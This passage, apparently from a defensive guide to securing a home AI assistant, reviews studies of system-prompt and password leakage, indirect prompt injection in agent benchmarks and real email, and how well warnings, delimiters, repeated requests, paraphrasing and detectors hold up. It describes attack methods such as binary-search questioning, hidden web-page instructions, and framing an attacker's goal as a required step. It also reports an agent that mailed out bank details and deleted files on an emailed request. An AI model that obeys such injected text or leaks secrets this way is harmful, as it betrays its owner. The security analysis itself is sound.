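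A visitor could exploit this by chatting at length about recipes before asking for the alarm code. Starting a fresh conversation for each request would prevent that. It would not help when a model detects the rule but ranks it below the user's request, since that happened even when no exchanges separated the two. Geng and colleagues found signs of this wrong ranking in a small model too. Llama-8B pointed out the contradiction between the system's and user's instructions in 15.9% of its answers. Of those answers, 50.3% followed the user's instruction and 20.4% followed the system's.

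Kariyappa and Suh found a third kind of failure, in which the reasoning was right but the answer still broke the rule. In one example, the system message contained a secret access code and an instruction to keep it out of the response. The user asked for the instructions as program code. The model's reasoning included the requirement to leave the secret out, but the program it then wrote contained the secret.

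### Passwords and protected phrases

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes several tests of this kind. The gpt-oss format has two levels above the user: a system message for the company that hosts the model, and a developer message for whoever builds the application. OpenAI trained the models on conflicts between these levels. In the phrase test, one of these messages forbids the model to output a phrase, such as "access granted", and the user tries to trick the model into saying it. The password test uses a secret password instead. A score of 1 means the model resisted every attempt. The last column is for o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model.

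| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase, rule in system message | 0.793 | 0.912 | 0.937 |
| Phrase, rule in developer message | 0.661 | 0.909 | 0.912 |
| Password, rule in system message | 0.947 | 0.965 | 0.982 |
| Password, rule in developer message | 0.946 | 1.000 | 0.947 |
| Extraction of the exact system prompt | 0.881 | 0.832 | 0.993 |
| Phrase allowed only under a secret condition | 0.639 | 0.780 | 0.917 |

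The smaller model was nearly as good as the others at protecting passwords but much worse at withholding a phrase, especially when the rule was in the developer message. OpenAI did not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the user knows the phrase and can ask for it indirectly in many ways, but doesn't know the password, which also looks more like something to protect. OpenAI concluded that the gpt-oss models generally do worse than o4-mini at keeping users from overriding system messages, and that developers can train them further if they need to.

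A score of 0.946 means that about one attempt in nineteen succeeded. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, thirteen of them would give an attacker a better than even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.946¹³ ≈ 51%). The visitor may do better by trying to extract the whole system prompt, which would reveal the alarm code if the code is stored there. About 12% of such attempts on gpt-oss-20b succeeded, more than twice the success rate for passwords, though the comparison is rough because the tests used different prompts.

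Older open-weight models did far worse. Zhang and colleagues used attacks written for the online game Tensor Trust in IHEval's two password tasks. The model plays a security system that grants access only to someone who enters the right password. Llama-3.1-70B protected its system message in 25.2% of the extraction attempts and Qwen-2-72B in 34.7%, compared with 96.7% for GPT-4o. A stricter system message raised the average for all the models from 33.3 to 45.2.

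The newest results for open-weight models are better still, at least on fixed requests. In McCauley and colleagues' disclosure tests, Gemma 4 26B-A4B scored 96.2% without reasoning and 99.5% with it, but Qwen 3 235B-A22B scored 56.0%. The tests had only 35 scenarios, each run five times, and they covered customer records and tool output, not passwords.

None of these studies includes an open-weight model from 2026 with 12 billion parameters or fewer. Xu and colleagues tested several such models, but only against attacks in tool results. The results for Gemma 4 26B-A4B give some reason to hope that smaller models in the same family also protect secrets well. But models differ widely, so an owner would need to test the particular model before relying on it to protect secrets.

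### Human attackers

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues argue in *Gandalf the Red* (2025) that many attacks in public benchmarks are not adaptive and that model developers easily block them. Their company, Lakera, runs an online game called Gandalf in which people try to talk a language model into giving away a password. Players see each answer and use it to improve their next attempt. Pfister and colleagues released 279,000 of these attacks.

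An attack in the game succeeds if the player obtains the password, whatever form the answer takes. This works better than having a program search the answers for the password, which would miss an answer that spelled it backwards or described it in a riddle.

Pfister and colleagues measure security by the attacker failure rate, which is the share of attackers who never succeed, however many attempts they make. Suppose ten visitors each try ten times to get the alarm code, and five of them succeed on their last attempt. The attack success rate is 5%, because only 5 of the 100 attempts worked. The attacker failure rate is 50%, because five of the ten visitors never got the code. For a secret, the attacker failure rate is more informative, because a single success is enough to reveal it.

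Pfister and colleagues also combined the game's attacks with data from ordinary users and found that a defensive system prompt can make an application less useful even when it blocks no requests. One sign is shorter answers. Counting refusals does not detect this loss, so they suggest comparing the length of answers with and without the defence.

To weigh the two sides, they define the value of a defence as

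V = (1 − λ)Q + λR,

where Q is security, for example the attacker failure rate, and R is usefulness, for example the share of ordinary conversations that the defence does not interrupt. The developer chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1, according to how much usefulness matters. Suppose a strict prompt stops 90% of attackers and leaves 70% of ordinary conversations undisturbed, while a mild one stops 60% and leaves 98% undisturbed (the numbers are invented). At λ = 0.8, the mild prompt is better, with 0.90 against 0.74. At λ = 0.1, the strict one is better, with 0.88 against 0.64. The owner of a burglar alarm would presumably choose a low λ, and even the strict prompt would let one attacker in ten have the code.

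Pfister and colleagues found that restricting an application to a narrow purpose generally made it more secure. They also recommend combining several defences and taking a user's earlier attempts into account. Tracking earlier attempts would suit the kitchen tablet, which could stop answering after a few suspicious requests. Their data come from commercial models, so they show what persistent people do but not how often those people would succeed against an 8-billion-parameter model at home.

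### Leaking a secret without quoting it

A rule against revealing the alarm code has to cover more than writing out its four digits in order. The model can also reveal the code by translating it, describing it or using it in a calculation.

The fourteen yes-or-no questions mentioned earlier work by halving the range of possible codes. If the visitor learns whether the code is below 5000, only 5,000 of the 10,000 possibilities remain, and each further question can halve the range again. After *k* truthful answers, at most 10,000 / 2ᵏ codes remain, rounded up. Fourteen answers are always enough to identify the code because they can distinguish 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possibilities, while thirteen can distinguish only 8,192. After seven answers, the visitor has at most 79 codes left and might try them on the alarm's keypad.

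None of the fourteen answers contains a digit of the code, so a program that searches the output for the code would find nothing. Refusing may not help either, because if the model says "no" to every wrong range and refuses only when the range is right, each refusal means "yes". To leak nothing, the assistant would have to respond the same way whatever the code was.

Small models have one accidental advantage here because they make mistakes when comparing numbers. If a model answers each question correctly with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, all fourteen answers are right only 49% of the time. However, the visitor can ask the same question in several ways and take the majority answer, so an owner would not want to rely on these mistakes for protection.

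### What can stay in the system prompt

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance for programmers, includes *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* in its list of the ten main risks of applications built on language models. The entry advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It recommends storing passwords, access keys and similar data elsewhere, and checking permissions without relying on the model.

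According to OWASP, the main danger when a prompt leaks comes from what it contains or is supposed to enforce, such as a password or a limit on a user's permissions. Disclosing the wording itself matters less, because attackers can work out many of an application's rules just by using the application.

A system prompt is therefore a good place for text that anyone may read. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude models, which Zhang and colleagues cite as an example of developers regulating a model's behaviour through system messages. A home assistant's prompt can contain its name, its tone, the bin collection days and the instruction to talk only about household matters. It could even contain the guest Wi-Fi password if the owner would give it to any visitor who asked. The prompt doesn't need an instruction to keep these things secret, and leaving it out avoids needless refusals.

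Publishing the rules can help people break them, since a visitor who has read a rule can word a request to get around it. This is a reason to keep a rule secret if it protects something valuable. The rule about household matters protects little, because a visitor who got around it would only gain something like help with a crossword.

The alarm code is different because only the owner should have it, and the assistant does not need it to summarise her mail or answer questions about recipes. If the code is not in the context a visitor types into, no wording can extract it. The separate completion contexts described later are based on this idea.

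## Hidden instructions in what the model reads, and the effect of size

Removing the alarm code from the context protects it from the visitor in the kitchen. An attacker who e-mails the owner may want something else, such as a copy of a bank letter or a message sent in her name. The assistant needs its tools to be useful, so she can't remove them as well. She might try a larger model, hoping it will better distinguish her requests from a stranger's. Among models that fit on a home computer, a larger one often doesn't help, and in some model families attacks succeed more often against the larger models.

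### Fifteen models and one attack

Xu and colleagues, at the University of Tokyo and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, measured how often attacks succeed against unprotected small models, as a baseline for the defences covered in later sections. They tested 13 models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters and, for comparison, two larger ones, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each model ran in AgentDojo's standard agent, first on the 97 user tasks without an attack, then on pairs of a user task and an attack, 929 of which count towards the attack success rate.

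The main attack used a fixed template from AgentDojo, into which the software inserts the attacker's goal. Xu and colleagues set the temperature to zero, switched off the models' written reasoning and ran each configuration once. The results therefore provide little evidence about an attacker who revises the text after a failure, or about a model that reasons before it acts. The 929 pairs also reuse the same user tasks and attacker goals, so they provide less evidence than 929 independent trials would.

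Across all 15 models, 2,322 of 13,935 attacks (16.7%) succeeded. For the 13 small models, the rate was 15.2%. The table compares models within three families. The number in each model's name is roughly its size in billions of parameters.

| Family | Model | Successful attacks out of 929 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1.7B | 63 |
| Qwen3 | 4B | 115 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 181 |
| Qwen3 | 32B | 278 |
| Gemma 4 | E2B | 6 |
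| Gemma 4 | E4B | 75 |
| Gemma 4 | 12B | 357 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4B | 191 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B | 114 |

In the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, every increase in size brought more successful attacks. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model carried out almost sixty times as many as the smallest Gemma model. Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to inject. In Qwen3.5, however, the larger model carried out 40% fewer attacks than the smaller one. Training also matters when size stays the same. A later version of Qwen3-4B, Instruct-2507, carried out 156 attacks, compared with 115 for the original.

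Xu and colleagues also tested eight of the models with a wording that names the tools the attacker wants the agent to call. This raised the success rate only from 16.9% to 17.5%, so an attacker gains very little from knowing which tools an assistant has.

Another attack told the agent to open a web address chosen by the attacker, using a tool that only fetches pages. It succeeded in 85 of 168 episodes (51%), although these covered a much narrower set of tasks. In one task, the address was to include the text of a page the agent had just read, so fetching it would have sent that text to the attacker. A read call can therefore leak information if the attacker chooses the address. The household assistant's read call only fetches the owner's mail, but adding a tool that opens links would create this risk.

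### How a weak model can look safe

To succeed in AgentDojo, an attack usually needs the agent to find the right tool and call it with the right arguments, sometimes several times in a row. A model that can't do this for its user can't do it for an attacker either. If *f* is the probability that the model adopts the attacker's instruction, and *c* is the probability that it then carries the instruction out correctly, the attack success rate is

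ASR = *f* × *c*.

Suppose model A adopts 60% of injected instructions but carries out only 20% of those correctly, while model B adopts 20% and carries out 90% of those correctly (the numbers are invented). The attack success rate is then 12% for model A and 18% for model B, so model A looks safer even though it adopts injected instructions three times as often. If an update improved model A's tool calls so that it also carried out 90% correctly, its attack success rate would rise to 54%.

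Xu and colleagues' figures for benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks a model completes when there is no attack, give a rough estimate of *c*. The table below sorts all 15 models by this share, and the last column divides the attack success rate by it.

| Model | Benign utility | Attack success rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.5% | 6.8% | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 3.6% | 0.17 |
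| Qwen3-4B | 33.0% | 12.4% | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 38.1% | 0.6% | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.4% | 19.5% | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 49.5% | 8.1% | 0.16 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 52.6% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 61.9% | 16.8% | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.0% | 29.9% | 0.45 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 72.2% | 12.4% | 0.17 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 75.3% | 31.9% | 0.42 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 81.4% | 38.4% | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.7% | 20.6% | 0.23 |
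| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 90.7% | 22.7% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.8% | 12.3% | 0.13 |

The ratio does not measure *f*, because the attackers' goals may be easier or harder than the users' tasks, but it is more useful for comparing models within a family. From Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-32B, the attack success rate more than quadrupled, while the ratio rose only from 0.39 to 0.45. The larger Qwen3 models may be only slightly more likely to try to follow an attacker's instruction, but better at carrying it out.

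Skill explains the Gemma 4 results less well. The ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.47, so the larger models were more vulnerable even relative to their ability. The smallest, E2B, completed more ordinary tasks than Qwen3-4B but carried out 6 attacks, compared with Qwen3-4B's 115. Something other than a general lack of ability must have stopped the rest, perhaps its training, but the figures don't identify the cause.

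Across the 15 models, benign utility and attack success have a correlation of about 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Ability therefore accounts for some of the differences in attack success between models but leaves much unexplained. Granite 4.2 8B and LFM2.5-2.6B completed similar shares of ordinary tasks, yet attacks succeeded against Granite more than twice as often.

Llama-3.1-8B has the second-lowest attack success rate in the table but fails four out of five ordinary tasks, so attack success alone is a poor basis for choosing the household assistant's model. LFM2.5-2.6B has the same ratio and completes 72% of ordinary tasks. To find out how much of a low attack success rate comes from incapacity, the owner could use AgentDojo's check, which gives the agent the attacker's goals openly.

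### Instructions on real web pages

Some attacks need hardly any skill. For example, an e-mail can tell the assistant to describe a product favourably in its summary, or to leave out another message. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) studied attacks closer to this kind in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, using texts that people had already placed on the web.

Researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches to exclude pages such as tutorials on the subject. They found injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. This is a lower limit because the search could find only phrasings they had anticipated. With two other sources, they collected 15,387 instructions, about 87% of which would be invisible to people viewing the page.

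Many of these texts are meant to frustrate automated readers. Some ask for random numbers instead of a summary, and others try to make software that writes job applications reveal itself. Other texts are written for gain and ask the model to recommend a product or give a job candidate top marks.

Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different hidden instructions and had 13 models summarize the pages containing them, in four formats, for 5,200 runs. The models had no tools. The researchers read every answer to see whether the model followed the hidden instruction and whether it warned about it.

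| Group | Models | Runs | Instruction followed | Injection pointed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, up to 8B | 3 | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium, 8B to 70B | 5 | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large, 70B and above | 3 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed, size unknown | 2 | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

Here the small models did worst. A likely reason is that printing random numbers takes no skill with tools, so weak models are no longer protected by their inability to use them. In the formula, *c* is close to 1 for every model, and the differences mostly reflect *f*. The small models also seldom pointed out the injection. In six cases, a model of any size that did identify the instruction followed it anyway.

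The small group contains only three models, one of which has 0.8 billion parameters, and its rate is based on 50 successful runs. The medium group includes Qwen3.5-9B, which many people would run at home. The study is therefore better evidence of a difference between very small models and the rest than of a steady decline in the rate as models get larger.

The format of the page mattered at least as much. When the researchers stripped a page down to plain text, the small models followed 8.0% of the instructions and the other groups 2.4–3.4%. Conversion to plain text removes the HTML that shows a passage is in a comment or hidden by a style, so the passage looks like any other sentence. The household assistant would face this problem if its mail program converted messages to plain text before the model read them. The owner would see nothing unusual when she read the same e-mail on her phone.

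Keeping the HTML makes the input much longer, though, which is a problem for small models. Many runs failed because the page exceeded the model's context, and these failures count as unsuccessful attacks. Leaving out failed runs raises the small models' attack success rate from 4.2% to 5.0%, but the other groups stay at 1.3% or below, so context limits do not explain the difference between the groups.

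### Why the tests disagree about size

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied how models represent instructions internally. They compared five sizes of Qwen2.5, an older model family, with one another and with Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote 480 artificial prompts by combining 40 attack texts, six ways of framing them and two kinds of harmless data.

| Model | Benign accuracy | Attack success rate |
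|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 75% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 91.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 4-bit | 100% | 42.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 27.1% |

The attack success rate was highest at 7 billion parameters. The drop at 14 billion may be due to chance, since each model was tested on at most 480 prompts, or to compression, since only that model ran with 4-bit weights. Dividing attack success by benign accuracy gives ratios between 0.37 and 0.47, with no steady trend across the five sizes. Yu and colleagues conclude that parameter count alone does not explain vulnerability, and suggest that training and the chat template may cause the differences between models.

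In another of their experiments, on Qwen2.5-7B, success depended strongly on the attacker's goal. Some texts asking for a fixed word or number succeeded 83% of the time, and those asking the model to repeat a given string always did. Texts that demanded a particular structure or an answer in Pig Latin never succeeded. The model's overall rate would therefore be very different if the collection had more texts of one kind.

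Temperature may also have a small effect. In a test with 300 prompts, attack success rose from 46.0% at a temperature of zero to 52.1% at 0.7, though the margins of error overlap. Xu and colleagues used zero, while llama.cpp defaults to 0.8.

*INFUSE*, a benchmark for agents that work by typing commands on a computer, gives yet another order. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) combined 40 tasks, such as fixing a program or organizing files, with 56 attacks, such as uploading a private key. They hid the attacks in places like file contents, file names and command output. A language model judged whether the attack had influenced the agent's actions, and a program separately looked for concrete traces, such as a changed file. The table gives the results for the open-weight models.

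| Model | Tasks completed without attack | Influenced, according to the judge | Traces found by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.5% | 29.9% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 22.0% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 62.5% | 18.7% | 11.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.5% | 13.8% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.0% | 10.4% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72.5% | 20.9% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.5% | 25.7% | 18.4% |

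In the Llama and Gemma families, the larger model was safer. In Xu and colleagues' study, the opposite was true of the newer Gemma 4 models. Among the Qwen models, attack success rose with size, but the smallest model also belongs to a newer generation, so its size may not be why it did best.

Llama-3.2-3B seems to contradict the idea that weak models look safe, because it completed the fewest tasks of the seven and was influenced most often. Part of the explanation is that the judge counts an attack as successful once it affects the agent's actions, even if the agent then carries it out badly. When attacks are measured by concrete traces instead, the gap between the two Llama models shrinks from 7.9 percentage points to 2.3. Some attacks may also require only one short command, which a weak model can copy from the text even if it can't complete the user's longer task.

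The judge itself is imperfect. Compared with human reviewers, it tended to miss compromised runs, so the true rates may be higher.

The software around the model can also affect whether an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had succeeded in their simple command-line agent and repeated them with the same closed models in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 succeeded again. Some of this drop would probably occur in any repetition, because they had selected only successful runs, but the result is another reason not to treat an attack success rate as a fixed property of a model.

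Llama-3.1-8B, which appears in several of these studies, shows how far the figures can diverge.

| Source | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | All four AgentDojo environments | 3.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Command-line tasks, scored by a judge | 22.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | Artificial prompts | 27.1% |
| Yu and colleagues | 240 AgentDojo runs in the Slack environment | 32.5% |
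| Yu and colleagues | 96 AgentDojo runs for comparing interventions | 83.3% |

Even two tests based on AgentDojo can give 3.6% and 83.3% for the same model when researchers use different attacks and select different runs.

### A local model with access to real e-mail

In Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026), a journalist tried something close to the household assistant with a real mail account, instead of the simulated applications used in benchmarks. The journalist installed OpenClaw, a program that connects a language model to other software and services, on a small separate computer with a new e-mail account and fake files. The model was the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, running locally on a gaming PC. Every five minutes, OpenClaw prompted it to read and summarize the latest unread e-mail.

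The journalist then wrote to the account from an unfamiliar address and asked the agent to find some bank details and send them back. The agent searched the documents folder, picked out a fake bank statement and sent it as an attachment. The e-mail had not named the file or explained how to send a reply. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that naming the tools adds little to an attack.

Two more e-mailed requests, each with an everyday excuse, got the agent to delete the documents folder and to download and run a program. It objected to none of the requests. The journalist had inspected the model's written reasoning after the first attack and found that the model decided to act on the e-mail, so reasoning before acting did not prevent the failure.

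Such attacks may not always work on Qwen3-8B. The article gives no success rate, and Xu and colleagues measured a rate of 19.5% for the same model with reasoning switched off. The journalist wrote each e-mail for this agent and gave the agent access to the command line, which offers many ways to complete a request. Unlike the household assistant's instructions, the agent's also contained no rule against sending mail.

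The journalist repeated the tests on several inexpensive closed models. GPT-4o-mini was as willing as Qwen3 to send out the bank details. GPT-5-Nano read the documents but asked for confirmation before going further. Two of Google's Gemini Flash models refused to delete files or run programs without confirmation. They did look for the bank details until a usage limit ended the test.

Android Authority concludes that bigger, modern models are more robust. The test doesn't show that size makes them more robust, because it did not compare larger and smaller versions of the same model, and a newer model may have had better training. Nguyen and colleagues found the same difference between the two OpenAI models, with attack success rates of 33.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 8.4% for GPT-5-Nano.

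### What size does and does not predict

Within one generation of a model family, a larger model usually completes more tasks. If an attack requires several correct tool calls, that extra ability also helps the attacker. Replacing a 4-billion-parameter model with a 12-billion-parameter one may therefore make attacks succeed more often. The results for Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and Llama show that attacks may also succeed less often, presumably because training can offset the effect of greater ability.

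Size is a much weaker predictor for comparing models from different families. Xu and colleagues' study includes four models with about 8 billion parameters. Out of 929 attacks, Llama-3.1 carried out 33, Ministral 3 carried out 131, Qwen3 carried out 181 and Granite 4.2 carried out 296. This ninefold range is wider than the range across all four sizes of Qwen3.

Choosing a very small model for safety would be a mistake even where attacks on it have a low measured success rate. The tests on web pages suggest that it may still follow simple instructions that change a summary, and an update that improves its tool calling can remove its protection against harder attacks. To notice this, the owner would have to test again after every change of model whether it completes ordinary tasks, first without an attack and then with one.

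Qwen3.5-9B had the best combination of ability and resistance in Xu and colleagues' study, completing 93.8% of ordinary tasks and carrying out 12.3% of the attacks. That attack success rate is still high for an assistant that can send mail in its owner's name. If each attempt independently had a 12.3% chance of success, a stranger who sent six different e-mails would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once.

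## Warnings, delimiters, repetition and filters

An owner who has picked a fairly resistant model can also change the text it receives. Before the household assistant reads an e-mail, the program that fetches the e-mail can add a warning, mark where the e-mail begins and ends, have a model rewrite it, or run a detector that removes suspicious sentences. The program can also repeat the owner's request after the text of the e-mail. None of these changes requires retraining the assistant's model, and most take only a few lines of code.

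### How each defence changes the text

Suppose the owner asks for a summary of the day's mail, which includes a message from the school asking her to return a form by Friday. The table shows what the model receives under each defence.

| Defence | What the model receives | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A sentence telling it not to carry out instructions in what follows, then the e-mail | The model applies the sentence to everything after it |
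| Spotlighting | The e-mail between special markers, with a rule about marked text in the system prompt | The model connects the markers with the rule |
| Sandwiching | The e-mail, then the owner's request again | The model follows the latest instruction |
| Paraphrasing | A rewritten version of the e-mail | The rewriting removes the attack and keeps the information |
| Detector | The e-mail without the sentences that look like an attack | The detector tells attacks from ordinary sentences |

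*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, including a warning placed before every tool result. Another was spotlighting, which wrapped every tool result in markers and added a rule to the system prompt against following instructions between them.

Warnings and spotlighting are prompt-level controls, so they depend on the model interpreting the rule correctly, applying it throughout a stranger's text, and still reporting what the text says. The markers used in spotlighting are usually ordinary text. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, even the chat template's role markers, which appear throughout training, often had little effect on the models' internal state. Markers that an owner has just invented may have even less effect. An attacker who knows the closing marker can also write it into the e-mail, so that the rest of the message appears to be outside the marked text.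 Choosing a new random marker for each e-mail prevents this.

Zhang and colleagues found that when messages conflicted, the latest one had a particularly strong effect. An e-mail normally arrives after the owner's request, so sandwiching uses this tendency by having the program repeat the request after the e-mail. Because an agent works in a loop, the program has to repeat the request after every tool result.

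Paraphrasing uses an extra completion to rewrite the e-mail in neutral language, and the assistant reads only the new version. This works if an attack depends on its exact wording or commanding tone. But the rewriting model has to read the original, so the attack might mislead it too.

Detectors are usually small classifiers that developers train on examples of attacks and harmless text. Ma and colleagues had three of them score each sentence of a tool result and removed the sentences that any given detector flagged. Ordinary mail is full of instructions, such as the school's request to return the form, which a detector can mistake for attacks. Even with a low error rate, a detector is likely to remove something harmless if it checks enough sentences. If it wrongly removes 1% of harmless sentences and the day's mail contains 120 of them, the probability that it removes at least one is 1 −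 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. The error rate and sentence count are invented, and the calculation treats the errors as independent.

### Results for eight open-weight models

Xu and colleagues tested AgentDojo's own versions of three of these defences on eight of their 15 models: five sizes and versions of Qwen3, two Gemma 4 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the same fixed attack template as in their main experiment and ran 7,432 attacked episodes for each defence.

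| Defence | Attack success | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.93% | 47.2% | 37.4% | 32,500 |
| Spotlighting | 16.54% | 43.7% | 36.7% | 30,000 |
| Repeated request | 13.04% | 47.6% | 40.3% | 83,100 |
| Detector | 3.01% | 26.7% | 19.5% | 23,000 |

Spotlighting made almost no difference. It prevented 29 of the 1,258 attacks that succeeded without a defence, and the models completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks with it. These results are averaged across models, so spotlighting may have helped one and harmed another.

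Repeating the request reduced successful attacks by 23% without reducing benign utility. For the stranger with six e-mails, this would lower the chance of at least one success from 67% to 57%. Repeating the request also used about two and a half times as many tokens. The repeated sentences alone probably don't account for the 50,000 extra tokens per episode. A small model may sometimes mistake the repeated request for a new one and start the task again. On a home computer, the extra tokens slow every answer.

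The detector stopped far more attacks than the other two, with 224 attacks still succeeding, but benign utility fell from 47.2% to 26.7%. Part of the drop in attack success may come from agents getting less done. This can't explain the whole drop, because attack success divided by benign utility also fell, from 0.36 to 0.11.

Ma and colleagues found a similar drawback in larger models. With either of two detectors, PIGuard or ProtectAI, every model completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks. Even the large model DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed only 54.4% of them with PIGuard, down from 89.5%. The detectors had removed harmless text that the agents needed.

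An owner would probably notice an assistant that fails almost half the tasks it used to complete, and might switch the detector off. Missing sentences in a summary are harder to notice. If the detector removes the school's deadline, the summary will still read well, and the owner may never learn about the deadline.

### Attacks disguised as ordinary content

The attack in Xu and colleagues' experiment was an open command. An attacker can also add text that resembles the rest of the document and leads the model to a false conclusion. In *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, Pai (2026) tested defences against this type of attack on 45 tasks, using invented financial, legal and general documents. For each task, a language model read the document and wrote the attack as an addition in the same style. One addition, written like an analyst's comment,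 argued that a fund's stated risk rating was too high.

Pai ran every task twice with different attack texts, giving 90 trials for each combination of model and defence. Another 90 trials used an open command to ignore earlier instructions. The table gives attack success rates. It omits the open-command column for Claude Haiku 4.5, which resisted every such command with or without a defence.

| Defence | Haiku 4.5, disguised | Llama 3.1 8B, disguised | Gemini 2.0 Flash, disguised | Llama 3.1 8B, open | Gemini 2.0 Flash, open |
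|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 22.2% | 21.1% | 21.1% | 38.9% |
| Spotlighting | 6.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| Sandwiching | 8.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 15.6% | 17.8% |
| Paraphrasing | 4.4% | 10.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Spotlighting appears to halve the attack success rate on Haiku, from 13 successes to 6, but a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in seven if the markers had no effect. On Llama, the two rates differ by a single attack. The experiment therefore provides only weak evidence that spotlighting protects Haiku against disguised attacks, and no evidence that it protects Llama.

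The evidence for paraphrasing is better. The probability of a difference this large by chance was 0.039 for Haiku, 0.041 for Llama and 0.0004 for Gemini. With so many defences and models compared, one or two results near 0.04 could easily be accidental, so only the Gemini result is strong by itself. But the attack success rate fell by more than half in all three models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

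Pai attributes spotlighting's failure on Llama to the model's weaker ability to follow instructions, and reports that in these failures Llama's answers never mentioned the markers. This would fit the result for the eight open-weight models. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because spotlighting also gave Gemini almost no protection against disguised attacks, while it cut the success rate of open commands from 38.9% to 11.1%. A warning against following instructions does little if nothing in the marked text looks like an instruction. To resist the false comment about the fund, a model has to connect the markers with the rule and also treat the comment as a possible attempt to influence its answer. Haiku may sometimes do this. Llama is the only small model in the test, and it dates from 2024, so newer small models might do better.

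Paraphrasing requires less of the assistant's model. Llama completed 87.2% of its tasks with paraphrasing, compared with 75.0% without a defence and 68.3% with spotlighting. Most of its failures without a defence were refusals, and these disappeared with paraphrased documents.

However, Claude Haiku, a closed model, did all the paraphrasing. Someone who wants to keep their mail on their own computer would need a local model for this job. Pai argues that Haiku's ability did not cause the improvement, partly because Gemini, the larger model, gained more than Haiku did. This remains uncertain without a second paraphrasing model. Haiku also judged whether the attacks had succeeded, and no human checked its judgments.

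Even with a better model, paraphrasing would preserve false claims, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning of the text. If an e-mail falsely states that the plumber has a new bank account, the paraphrase should too. In Pai's financial tasks, where documents often contain recommendations, 13.3% of the disguised attacks on Llama still succeeded after paraphrasing.

The test also included Llama Guard 4, Meta's classifier for harmful content, which blocked any document it considered unsafe. It did not reduce the success rate of disguised attacks on Llama (24.4%, from only 45 trials). Such classifiers look for kinds of harmful content that do not include false risk ratings.

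### Attackers who revise their text

All the results so far are for attackers who don't know which defence they face. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) let attackers adapt to 12 published defences against prompt injection and attempts to obtain harmful answers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against spotlighting and sandwiching. An automated search then raised the attack success rate above 95% for both defences. In this search, a language model writes variations of an attack text, a program tries them on the defended agent, and the more successful ones become the basis for the next round.

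They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. These are counts, not rates, so they don't show which defence was harder to defeat.

In one successful attack on sandwiching, the injected text presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does not help, because the model carries out the attacker's step as part of fulfilling that request. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without these defences.

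Detectors did little better. The search program received each detector's confidence score, so it could check whether a change made the text look less suspicious. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors and 71% against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary notes about company procedure. A detector strict enough to remove them would also remove many harmless notes. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

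Fixed attacks may have low success rates for reasons other than the defences. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would appear to work. On the eight open-weight models, spotlighting hardly helped even against a fixed attack, so there is little reason to expect it to work against an adaptive one.

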